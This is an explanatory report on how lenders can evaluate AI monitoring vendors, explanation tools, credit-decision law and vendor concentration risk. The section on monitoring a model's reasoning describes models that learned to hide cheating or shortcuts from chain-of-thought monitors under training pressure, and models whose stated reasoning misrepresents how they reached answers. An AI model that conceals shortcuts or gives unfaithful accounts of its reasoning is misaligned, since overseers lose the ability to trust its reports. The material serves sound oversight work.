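Epic's figure may have been correct. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but he considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan team used criteria from two US health agencies, according to the NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute. Epic's first model also took antibiotic orders as an input, so it could give a high score to patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. A buyer who asks only for an accuracy figure would not learn how Epic defined sepsis or that the model used antibiotic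 orders.

Michigan was only one hospital system. In outside tests, the first model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. This time the results supported the vendor's claims, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

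Even so, no single threshold would have suited all four. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases, and its doctors could not have told why from the screen. At these thresholds, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

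The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. The model cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model would have caught only about 42% of the total. All four systems had tuned the model before using it, so the study does not show how it performs without tuning. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

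Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version three years after its replacement came out, so they weren't benefiting from the vendor's improvements.

### Target's unanswered alerts

A detector can also work well without preventing any harm. In November 2013, attackers used login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor to break into the network of Target, one of the largest American retailers. They took about 40 million card numbers and personal details of up to 70 million customers. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the attack. The staff worked from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some details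 may be wrong.

Target had bought monitoring software from FireEye, a security company. The software raised urgent alerts on November 30, when the attackers installed the program they would use to move data out, and again around December 2, when they updated it. Antivirus software from another vendor, Symantec, had flagged the same server around November 28. Target's security team did not act on the FireEye alerts. Target told Congress that it learned of the breach only on December 12, when the Justice Department contacted it.

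The team had only about two days to act. Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014) quotes press reporting that the first alerts came before any card data had left the network, but the data began to leave on December 2. Many firms would be too slow even now. In the FCA's review, more than a quarter of firms took three to five days to close an alert about a customer's name.

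FireEye's software could have deleted the malicious program automatically, but Target had not allowed this. Target may have had good reasons, since the software could have responded to a false alarm by deleting a legitimate program from the tills during the busiest shopping weeks of the year. Vendors with deep access to their clients' machines do make mistakes. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers. But a company that requires a human decision has to make sure that somebody makes it in time.

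Nobody has established why Target's staff did not respond. The Senate staff suggest that Target's staff could have dismissed the alert, which had the generic name "malware.binary", as a false positive if the system was raising alarms frequently. That would fit the arithmetic above, since people who read a hundred false alarms for every real one learn to expect another false one. Target had also been certified that September, when an outside assessor found that its payment network met the card industry's security standards.

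A monitoring vendor can reduce this risk by phoning the lender if nobody acknowledges a severe alert within, say, 15 minutes. Whoever answers still needs permission to disconnect a server or switch off the lender's credit model without first holding a meeting. The lender can also authorise the vendor in advance to take limited steps, such as sending all refusals to a human when the refusal rate suddenly doubles. The lender should authorise only steps that would do little damage if the alarm were false.

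### When the monitor reads the model's reasoning

The examples so far involve things a monitor can observe directly, such as names, vital signs and files. A monitor, often a second language model, can also read a language model's chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that this can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs, and that a weaker model can monitor a stronger one.

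The method works only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing, which depends on how its developer trained it. If training penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut, the model may stop taking the shortcut, or it may just stop mentioning it. OpenAI's researchers found that mild pressure improved behaviour, while strong pressure taught models to hide their intentions.

Google has since reported that a developer can apply this pressure by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts in a model's work also reached its written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them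 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

For a company that buys monitoring, the worst part is that the model could seem to improve while hiding more shortcuts. Suppose a model takes 1,000 shortcuts at the start and mentions 888 of them in its reasoning. If the total rises by 26%, to 1,260, and the model now hides 36.4% of them, it mentions only 801. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would raise about 10% fewer alerts, and the buyer would probably conclude that the model had improved, even though hidden shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459.

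Google's run was small and was not part of training any model it released, and the 26% measures cheating only indirectly, so nobody should apply these exact numbers to a commercial product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Neither a lender nor its monitoring vendor can tell from a model's reasoning whether such a penalty has shaped it. Even the developer may not know at the time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. This ability makes innocent-looking reasoning less reassuring, though it does not prove that a model is hiding anything. Researchers are only starting to measure how training produces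 such traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common.

In the meantime, the lender can ask the developer to state in the contract whether any training reward or penalty depended on the model's reasoning, and to notify the lender if that changes or if the developer discovers a mistake. The lender also needs a monitor that checks what the model did. If the assistant tells a customer that her payment has gone through, the monitor can check whether it did.

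### Testing a monitor with planted faults

A monitor that finds nothing is hard to interpret. In the FCA's data, 95% of the firms that screened their customers repeatedly had found no true matches since 2022. Most of these firms probably had no sanctioned customers, but a broken tool would have produced the same result.

A buyer can test a monitor by planting faults and counting how many it catches, without seeing how the vendor's software works. The FCA did this on a large scale for sanctions screening, using what A-Team Insight describes as an in-house tool that generates synthetic test data. Alerts identified the right person or organisation 90% of the time when the planted names matched the sanctions list exactly, and 75% of the time when the spelling varied slightly. Results improved during the programme, perhaps because firms knew the regulator was checking.

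Suppose the lender writes 30 harmful conversations of the kinds it fears and feeds them to its monitor, which catches them all. If the monitor's true miss rate were 10%, the chance of catching all 30 would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. The lender can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 10%. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts this upper limit at roughly 3 divided by *n* after a perfect score on *n* cases.

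A monitor that catches all 30 planted faults could still have a miss rate of almost 10%, which is hardly better than the detector in the earlier example that let 10 of 100 harmful conversations through. If the monitor misses even one of the 30, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 15%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the lender would need about 300 planted faults and no misses.

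The calculation also assumes that the planted faults are independent and representative of the real ones. Thirty rewordings of the same conversation are closer to one test than to thirty. The lender also can't plant a fault it hasn't thought of, and an unfamiliar fault may do the most damage. The synthetic transactions that the FCA has developed for testing money-laundering controls have the same limitation, because they contain well-established criminal techniques. The law firm TLT's *FCA synthetic data and anti money laundering project report* stresses that such data should complement live data, not replace it. The FCA's *Synthetic data anti money laundering project report* says that Napier AI, one of the FCA's partners in the project, has product experience in detecting financial crime. Such expertise makes the test cases more realistic, but a vendor that has seen the cases beforehand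 can tune its product to them, so the lender should keep some of its own cases secret.

The lender can't measure false alarms using planted faults alone, because a monitor that flagged every conversation would catch all 30. The lender also has to run the monitor on a larger set of ordinary conversations and count the alerts. It should repeat both tests whenever it changes the threshold and after every significant update to the monitor or the assistant.

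Most such tests stop once the alert appears, so Target's system would have passed. In a more useful version, the lender plants a few faults in the normal flow of work without warning the reviewers, and times how long they take to recognise each one and stop the transaction. One manager outside the review team has to know which cases are fake, so that the lender doesn't send real money to an invented customer or report a crime that didn't happen. The vendor can help design the test, but the lender has to run it because it tests the lender's own staff.

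## Can a company buy its explanations?

A monitor may show the lender that its credit model is refusing too many people, but it can't show why the model refused a particular applicant. Many lenders buy a separate product for that. Vendors use "explainability" for three different things, so a lender that needs one can easily buy another.

The most common product is a set of scores showing how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. Other vendors inspect a model's internals and try to trace the steps between input and output, as Goodfire does for OpenAI. Neither helps the refused applicant much. She wants to know which facts about her application led to the refusal, preferably including something she could change.

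*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, draws a related distinction. It uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how the model's inner workings produced it. A small decision tree offers both, because anyone can follow its rules from top to bottom. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, so companies analyse its decisions afterwards. The most popular tools for this are based on Shapley values.

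### How the baseline changes the reasons

Suppose a credit model gives each applicant a risk score, and the lender refuses anyone above 25. Let *a* be 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year and 0 if she didn't. Let *b* be 1 if she has high debts and 0 if she doesn't. The model is:

f = 10a + 10b + 20ab

Each problem adds 10 points, and having both adds another 20. An applicant with both scores 40, so the lender refuses her and then has to work out how many of those points came from the missed payment.

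The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a method in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and it can also answer such questions. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. It has to start from a comparison case, called the baseline.

An applicant with neither problem scores 0. Whichever comes first, the missed payment or the debts, adds 10 points, and the other then adds 30. Averaged over the two orders, each factor adds 20 points.

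If the comparison now starts with an applicant who has high debts but has never missed a payment, the starting score is 10. The refused applicant has high debts too, so her debts add nothing in either order. Her missed payment raises the score from 10 to 40 and is credited with all 30 points.

Both calculations are correct, and a vendor could choose either baseline in good faith. If 60% of the lender's applicants have high debts and 10% have missed a payment, the median applicant has high debts and no missed payments.

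| Baseline | Baseline's risk score | Points for the missed payment | Points for the debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (neither problem) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Median applicant (high debts only) | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Mean applicant (a = 0.1, b = 0.6) | 8.2 | 23.4 | 8.4 |

With the median baseline, the lender would tell the applicant only about the missed payment, which she can't undo. It wouldn't tell her that if she paid down her debts, her score would fall from 40 to 10 and she would be approved.

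*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point, or baseline, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the results. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the criteria for choosing a baseline can be unclear. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) reports that Google's guidance was to use a single baseline only when it is an informative comparison. For a refused applicant, someone the lender only just approved would be a more informative baseline than the median. A vendor is unlikely to know that, and some products pick a baseline automatically if the customer doesn't supply one.

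Real models have more than two inputs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives the general formula for input *i*:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs other than *i*. The model's output given only the inputs in *S* is v(S), so the last bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to that set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the answer.

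The software also has to fill in the inputs it treats as unknown. It can draw their values at random from all other applicants, or only from applicants who resemble this one. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that such choices give very different results. Some versions assign points to inputs that the model never uses.

For example, suppose a model uses only income, and the half of applicants with high incomes all live in the north of a city while the rest live in the south. Software that fills in a missing income from similar applicants can infer it from the address. It will then divide the points equally between income and address, although the model doesn't use the address. A lender could spend weeks investigating discrimination by neighbourhood in a model that uses only income, or send an applicant a false reason for its decision.

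### When two tools give different reasons

Shapley values are only one method. Another, LIME, slightly alters the applicant's data, measures how the predictions change, and fits a simpler model to the results. A lender that buys two tools may get different explanations for the same refusal.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

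The researchers then compared six methods on eight kinds of model and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. One of their measures is the share of top factors that two explanations have in common. If two tools each list four factors and have two in common, the agreement is 0.5. For a lender that sends applicants four reasons, two of those reasons would depend on which tool it had bought.

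In a second study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

These groups were small, and the methods and models date from 2022. Some disagreement is also harmless, because the tools measure different things. Almost all interviewees said that raw scores from different methods weren't comparable, and cared about which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether they helped or hurt. An applicant would care about the same things.

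*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), written partly by people at the AI monitoring company Arthur, proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Lenders would then have fewer contradictory explanations to deal with. But two tools can agree and both be wrong, so a buyer shouldn't accept agreement as proof of accuracy.

### Does the explanation match the model?

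Anyone can check an explanation of a formula as short as the one above, but for a large model there is no known correct explanation to check against. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this problem among the limits of current techniques. They also warn that explanations may misrepresent how a model reached its decision, change drastically after a small change in the input, or sound plausible but mislead. People can also manipulate models and explanation tools to produce misleading explanations.

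A company can ask a language model to explain an answer, but the explanation may not match how the model computed it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its arithmetic with traces of its internal computation. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

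Inspecting the model's internals was far more informative here than reading the model's own account. But inspection is slow and requires experts, and the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a lender can't yet buy it as a routine explanation for each refusal.

The reasoning a model writes out before answering is not a reliable account of how it reached the answer either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, but newer ones can have the same fault, as Google's misplaced training penalty showed. If the lender uses a language model to read applications, it should check the model's stated reasons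 before copying them into a refusal letter.

The lender can test an explanation tool on a model whose reasons it already knows. It could build a simple model that refuses anyone with debts above a certain limit and ignores everything else, then run the vendor's tool on it. If the tool gives the applicant's address as the reason for a refusal, the lender has found a problem before any customer did. A correct explanation is weaker evidence, since a tool that works on one rule may fail on a model with thousands of interacting inputs.

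The lender can also test explanations of the real model. If the tool names high debts as the main reason for a refusal, the lender can lower the debts in a copy of the application and run the model again. The result should change noticeably if the explanation is right. Repeating this for a few hundred refusals would show how often the stated reasons affect the result, and it doesn't require access to the vendor's code.

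### What must an American lender tell a refused applicant?

American law does not require a lender to explain its model. It requires the lender to give the applicant truthful reasons. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets out the rule, which is part of Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that wrote the regulation's current text.)

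The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. It must either give specific reasons in writing or tell her that she may ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, it has 30 days to answer.

The lender must give the principal reasons for its decision. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the official comments, more than four are unlikely to help her. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, even one whose connection with repayment is unclear, such as the age of her car. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

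So an applicant may receive an accurate reason that has little practical use. But the rule strictly requires accuracy, so a lender could breach it by relying on a tool that credits an input the model ignored. Using the median baseline from the earlier example could also breach the rule, because a lender may not leave out a principal reason for the refusal.

The regulation also allows different baselines. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for payment history and 20 for length of residence. Those who barely passed averaged 35 and 40, while all applicants averaged 60 and 45. She is furthest behind on length of residence under the first method (20 points, versus 5 for payment history), but on payment history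 under the second (30 points, versus 25 for length of residence). The lender may lawfully list either reason first.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard. In the formula with *a* and *b*, half of the refused applicant's 40 points come from the combination of the two, so the lender must decide how to divide them. Under the comments, the lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar. Whether a Shapley tool qualifies will depend partly on its baseline, so the lender needs to know which baseline the vendor used.

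The CFPB once gave more direct advice about complex models. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary of Circular 2022-03, the agency said a lender could not excuse itself because its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. In Circular 2023-03, it added that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still lists them.

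They were 2 of the 67 documents the agency withdrew that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final, because the agency was still reviewing which guidance to keep. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use the documents in court.

A lender's legal duty is the same after the withdrawal, because it comes from the regulation that the circulars interpreted. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors actually scored. The federal agency may now be less likely to pursue a lender that gets this wrong, but a lender would be unwise to send vague letters.

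Regulation B offers a lender some protection when an application comes through an intermediary that also sends the refusal notice. The lender is not liable for the intermediary's mistakes if the lender supplied accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes. To use this defence, the lender must know why it refused the applicant, so the defence can't help a lender whose vendor won't disclose the reasons.

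### Two secret scores in court

Two American court cases show what can happen when a vendor refuses to say how it calculated a score. In both, the buyer was a public body, which must respect the constitutional right to due process. That requirement does not apply to a private lender, but a lender could make the same mistakes as these buyers.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The report rated Loomis high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the weight given to each factor as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the company had produced it.

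The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Eric Loomis's sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds, including Loomis's criminal history. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The court ruled that a risk score must never be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. It also ordered that future reports warn judges about COMPAS's secrecy, possible racial disparities, and the lack of any study validating it in Wisconsin.

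The point about checking the answers is weaker than it sounds, because a loan applicant can confirm that she missed one payment without learning whether it lowered her score by 10 points or 30. The secrecy also hampered the court. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and the court approved its use of gender without deciding which side was right. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. Her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief explaining the tool.

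Houston's school district bought scores for its teachers from the software company SAS. The scores compared the progress of each teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. The district used the scores to define which teachers were ineffective, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of those teachers. SAS would not disclose its algorithms to the teachers or the district. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the school district did not check the scores or hire anyone else to do so.

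The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would have. A teacher who proved a mistake would not get a prompt correction, because the district would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, and that could change every other teacher's score.

The court let the teachers' main claim go to trial, finding that they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. It rejected their other claims, including the argument that using the scores was irrational, because the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. It did not order SAS to reveal anything. The judge wrote that if a public body makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

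The case settled before trial. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, published by the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not independently test, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. Education Week (2017) reported that the suit was one of more than a dozen like it that teachers' unions filed around the same time.

The outcomes differed mainly because of how much each score counted. The Wisconsin court accepted that COMPAS had not changed Loomis's sentence, while the Texas court did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore the score the district used to define bad teachers. It also mattered that Loomis could check his own answers, but a Houston teacher's score depended on test results from pupils across the state that she had no right to see. Still, it is uncomfortable that a man facing years in prison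 received less protection from a secret score than teachers facing dismissal.

A lender's credit score is more like the teacher scores in Houston than the risk score in Loomis, because it often decides the outcome alone. A buyer that accepts a vendor's secrecy also takes a risk. In Houston, SAS kept its trade secrets, but the district paid the teachers' legal costs and could no longer use such scores for the dismissals it had planned.

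### Is a better model worth more than an explanation?

There is a serious argument for using a model that nobody can explain, provided it has passed good tests. Doctors helped patients by prescribing aspirin for about 70 years before researchers found out how it worked. Suppose that, out of 100,000 creditworthy applicants, an opaque model wrongly refuses 3,000 and an explainable one wrongly refuses 4,000. If explanations allowed a tenth of those 4,000 to get their refusals reversed, 3,600 would still be wrongly refused. The explainable model would match the opaque one only if a quarter succeeded, which seems optimistic.

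The argument depends on how good the tests were and whether they covered people like the lender's own applicants. A New York study found that COMPAS predicted reoffending satisfactorily, but Wisconsin used the tool without a local study. Epic's first sepsis model produced very different results at different hospitals. A lender also has no repayment records for the people it refused. It could get some by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its pass mark and accepting some losses. Without something like this, a vendor can't truthfully claim to have validated the model's refusals.

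Explanations can also reveal faults that past results don't show. A model might have performed well because it relied on something temporary, such as which applicants were receiving a relief payment that has since ended. An explanation could alert the lender to this before the losses occur. Comparing past error rates doesn't capture this benefit.

An opaque model sometimes predicts no better than a simple one. Abrahamson's opinion cites a 2014 study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. A lender should therefore ask its vendor to beat a simple model on the lender's own records before accepting a model that is harder to explain.

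Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a similar approach for supervisors. They would let banks use some models that fall short of explainability standards, but only if the shortfall is limited and the performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. Banks would have to add safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shut-offs, and be ready to stop using a model quickly. They suggest tighter limits for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold.

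This is a sensible compromise, but a bank that buys its models will struggle to meet the conditions. The paper cites a British survey in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates holds that a bank must not treat a vendor's model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model, while American guidance on validation lets banks rely on other kinds of tests.

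Even if a bank supervisor waived its standards, an American lender would still owe each refused applicant accurate reasons. One way to reduce the conflict, which international insurance supervisors have suggested to insurers, is to make decisions with a simpler model and use the complex one to challenge its results. The lender could have a loan officer review an application whenever the two models give different results. But under Regulation B, if a credit score leaves an application undecided and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. The lender would therefore probably still need to find out why the complex model's result differed.

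## What happens when many companies rely on the same few vendors?

A lender that chooses its vendors carefully can still share a weakness with every competitor that chose the same ones. Supervisors call this concentration risk. BIS's *Sound management of third-party risk* (2026) defines it as the risk that arises when a bank depends on one or a few vendors, and notes that the same dependency can build up across a whole sector.

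A shared vendor can stop working, so that all its clients lose the service at once, or it can keep working and make the same mistake for all of them. Clients notice an outage within minutes, but a shared mistake may go unnoticed for years. Regulators have written their rules mainly with outages in mind.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can detect almost everything the computer does, but a fault can crash the whole machine.

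On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a faulty update, which was live for 78 minutes (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*). It crashed about 8.5 million devices (Microsoft, *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024), less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024). The harm was much greater than that share suggests because many CrowdStrike customers run critical services, as a Microsoft executive explained in Gately's *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (2024). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Machines that kept crashing often could not download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of the affected software was back online after ten days.

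CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a new type of detection rule, which was designed to use 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, and the software, which supplied only 20. For months this did no harm, because every rule of that type accepted anything in the 21st position. Then a rule in the July 19 update required a specific value there. The software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

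CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all accepted anything in the 21st position, and its stress test had the same gap. A separate program checked the new rules before release, but it assumed that the software would supply all 21 values, and adding another test with the same assumption would not have helped. The software had also passed Microsoft's certification programme, but that used the rule files that existed at the time, so it could not cover one written later.

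CrowdStrike also sent the update to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It now releases such updates in stages and lets customers decide when to install them. A lender can ask its AI monitoring vendor to do the same, and can test each update on a copy of its system first. It should also decide what happens when the monitor fails. If every loan needs the monitor's approval, a crash stops all lending, but if the monitor only observes, lending continues unmonitored.

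### How regulators oversee critical vendors

European banks' technology problems often start with a vendor. The first annual report under DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, traced a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The share is about one in five for cyber incidents at euro area banks (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). Neither figure measures how many of these problems affected several banks at once.

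A small lender can't make a cloud company improve its backups, however well it manages its contracts. The EU and the UK therefore let financial regulators directly oversee the most important vendors, known as critical third parties.

In the EU, the three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly designate critical technology vendors. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they collected the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, then assessed each vendor's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily clients could replace it. Vendors could object before the final decision.

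One of the authorities then becomes the vendor's lead overseer. It can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it can also oppose plans to subcontract critical work to a company outside the EU if this would pose a clear and serious risk to financial stability. A vendor that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a vendor with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total.

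These penalties do not apply to a vendor that cooperates but rejects a recommendation. It has 60 days to explain its refusal, and as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to stop using it. Regulators designate vendors partly because they are hard to replace, which weakens this threat.

In the UK, the Treasury designates vendors, usually on the advice of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA. These three regulators then oversee the vendors jointly and can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). Vendors must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and clients informed during major incidents. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties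 announced by Treasury* (2026) says that designation is not authorisation, so a vendor should not advertise it as a seal of approval. Banks in both jurisdictions remain responsible for managing their own vendors.

The EU designated 19 companies as critical third-party providers in November 2025 (ESMA, *List of designated CTPPs*, 2025). The UK designated four critical third parties in July 2026 and another five on November 17 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

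| Type of vendor | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Consulting and IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Telecoms and data centres | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Orange | None |
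| Software, financial data and payments | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, SAP | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

### Is any AI vendor covered?

Neither list includes a company whose main business is building or testing AI models. Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports that a committee of British MPs recommended earlier in 2026 that the Treasury designate both AI and cloud providers. The Treasury has not yet designated an AI specialist.

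The EU may act first. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. One of the officials, Marc Andries, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. They have reason to be interested, since some banks would probably rather buy from a vendor that a regulator already examines. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) notes that AI developers would come under the same framework as the large cloud providers.

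Some companies on the lists do sell AI oversight. Amazon Web Services, which is on both lists, makes the SageMaker tools for monitoring and explaining models. Accenture, which evaluates Claude for Anthropic, is on the EU's list, but the EU designated it for the technology services it provides to financial firms. Those services don't include testing a model for its developer, so the EU overseer would have little reason to examine that testing.

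Regulators would mostly ask even a designated AI monitoring vendor whether its service could withstand disruption. A monitor that ran without interruption for a year but missed half of the harmful conversations could do well in such an examination. British oversight covers only resilience, but under DORA overseers also assess the quality of a vendor's services, so the EU authorities could ask how often a monitor is wrong.

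One-off test reports probably fall outside DORA's definition of a technology service, so the EU's registers may also omit them. If 200 banks relied on the same testing firm's reports, the authorities might not see that reliance in the data they use to find critical vendors.

CrowdStrike itself is on neither list. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) observed that some vendors left off the EU's list could arguably meet the criteria, and that an outage on the day the list was published had shown how much the system depends on such companies. The outage occurred at Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, when a file used by its machine-learning bot detector grew too large and crashed the software that read it. Morgan Lewis suggests that regulators could reach such companies indirectly, by examining how designated vendors manage their subcontractors.

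### When every client misses the same fault

Suppose ten lenders each use a credit model with a serious fault, and an evaluator has a 10% chance of missing it. On average, one of the ten will end up with an undetected fault, whether they all use the same evaluator or each hires a different one.

If the shared evaluator runs the same test everywhere, it will either catch the fault at all ten lenders or miss it at all ten, so the chance that it goes undetected at every lender is 10%. With ten evaluators whose errors are independent, that chance is 0.1 to the power of 10, or one in ten billion. But the shared evaluator also gives a better chance that no lender has an undetected fault, 90% compared with about 35% under separate evaluators.

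Applicants are worse off when lenders all make the same mistakes. If one of ten lenders wrongly refuses a self-employed applicant, she can try the other nine, but if all ten have the same fault, she may not get a loan anywhere. The fault is also harder to discover, because no lender is approving similar applicants and finding that they repay.

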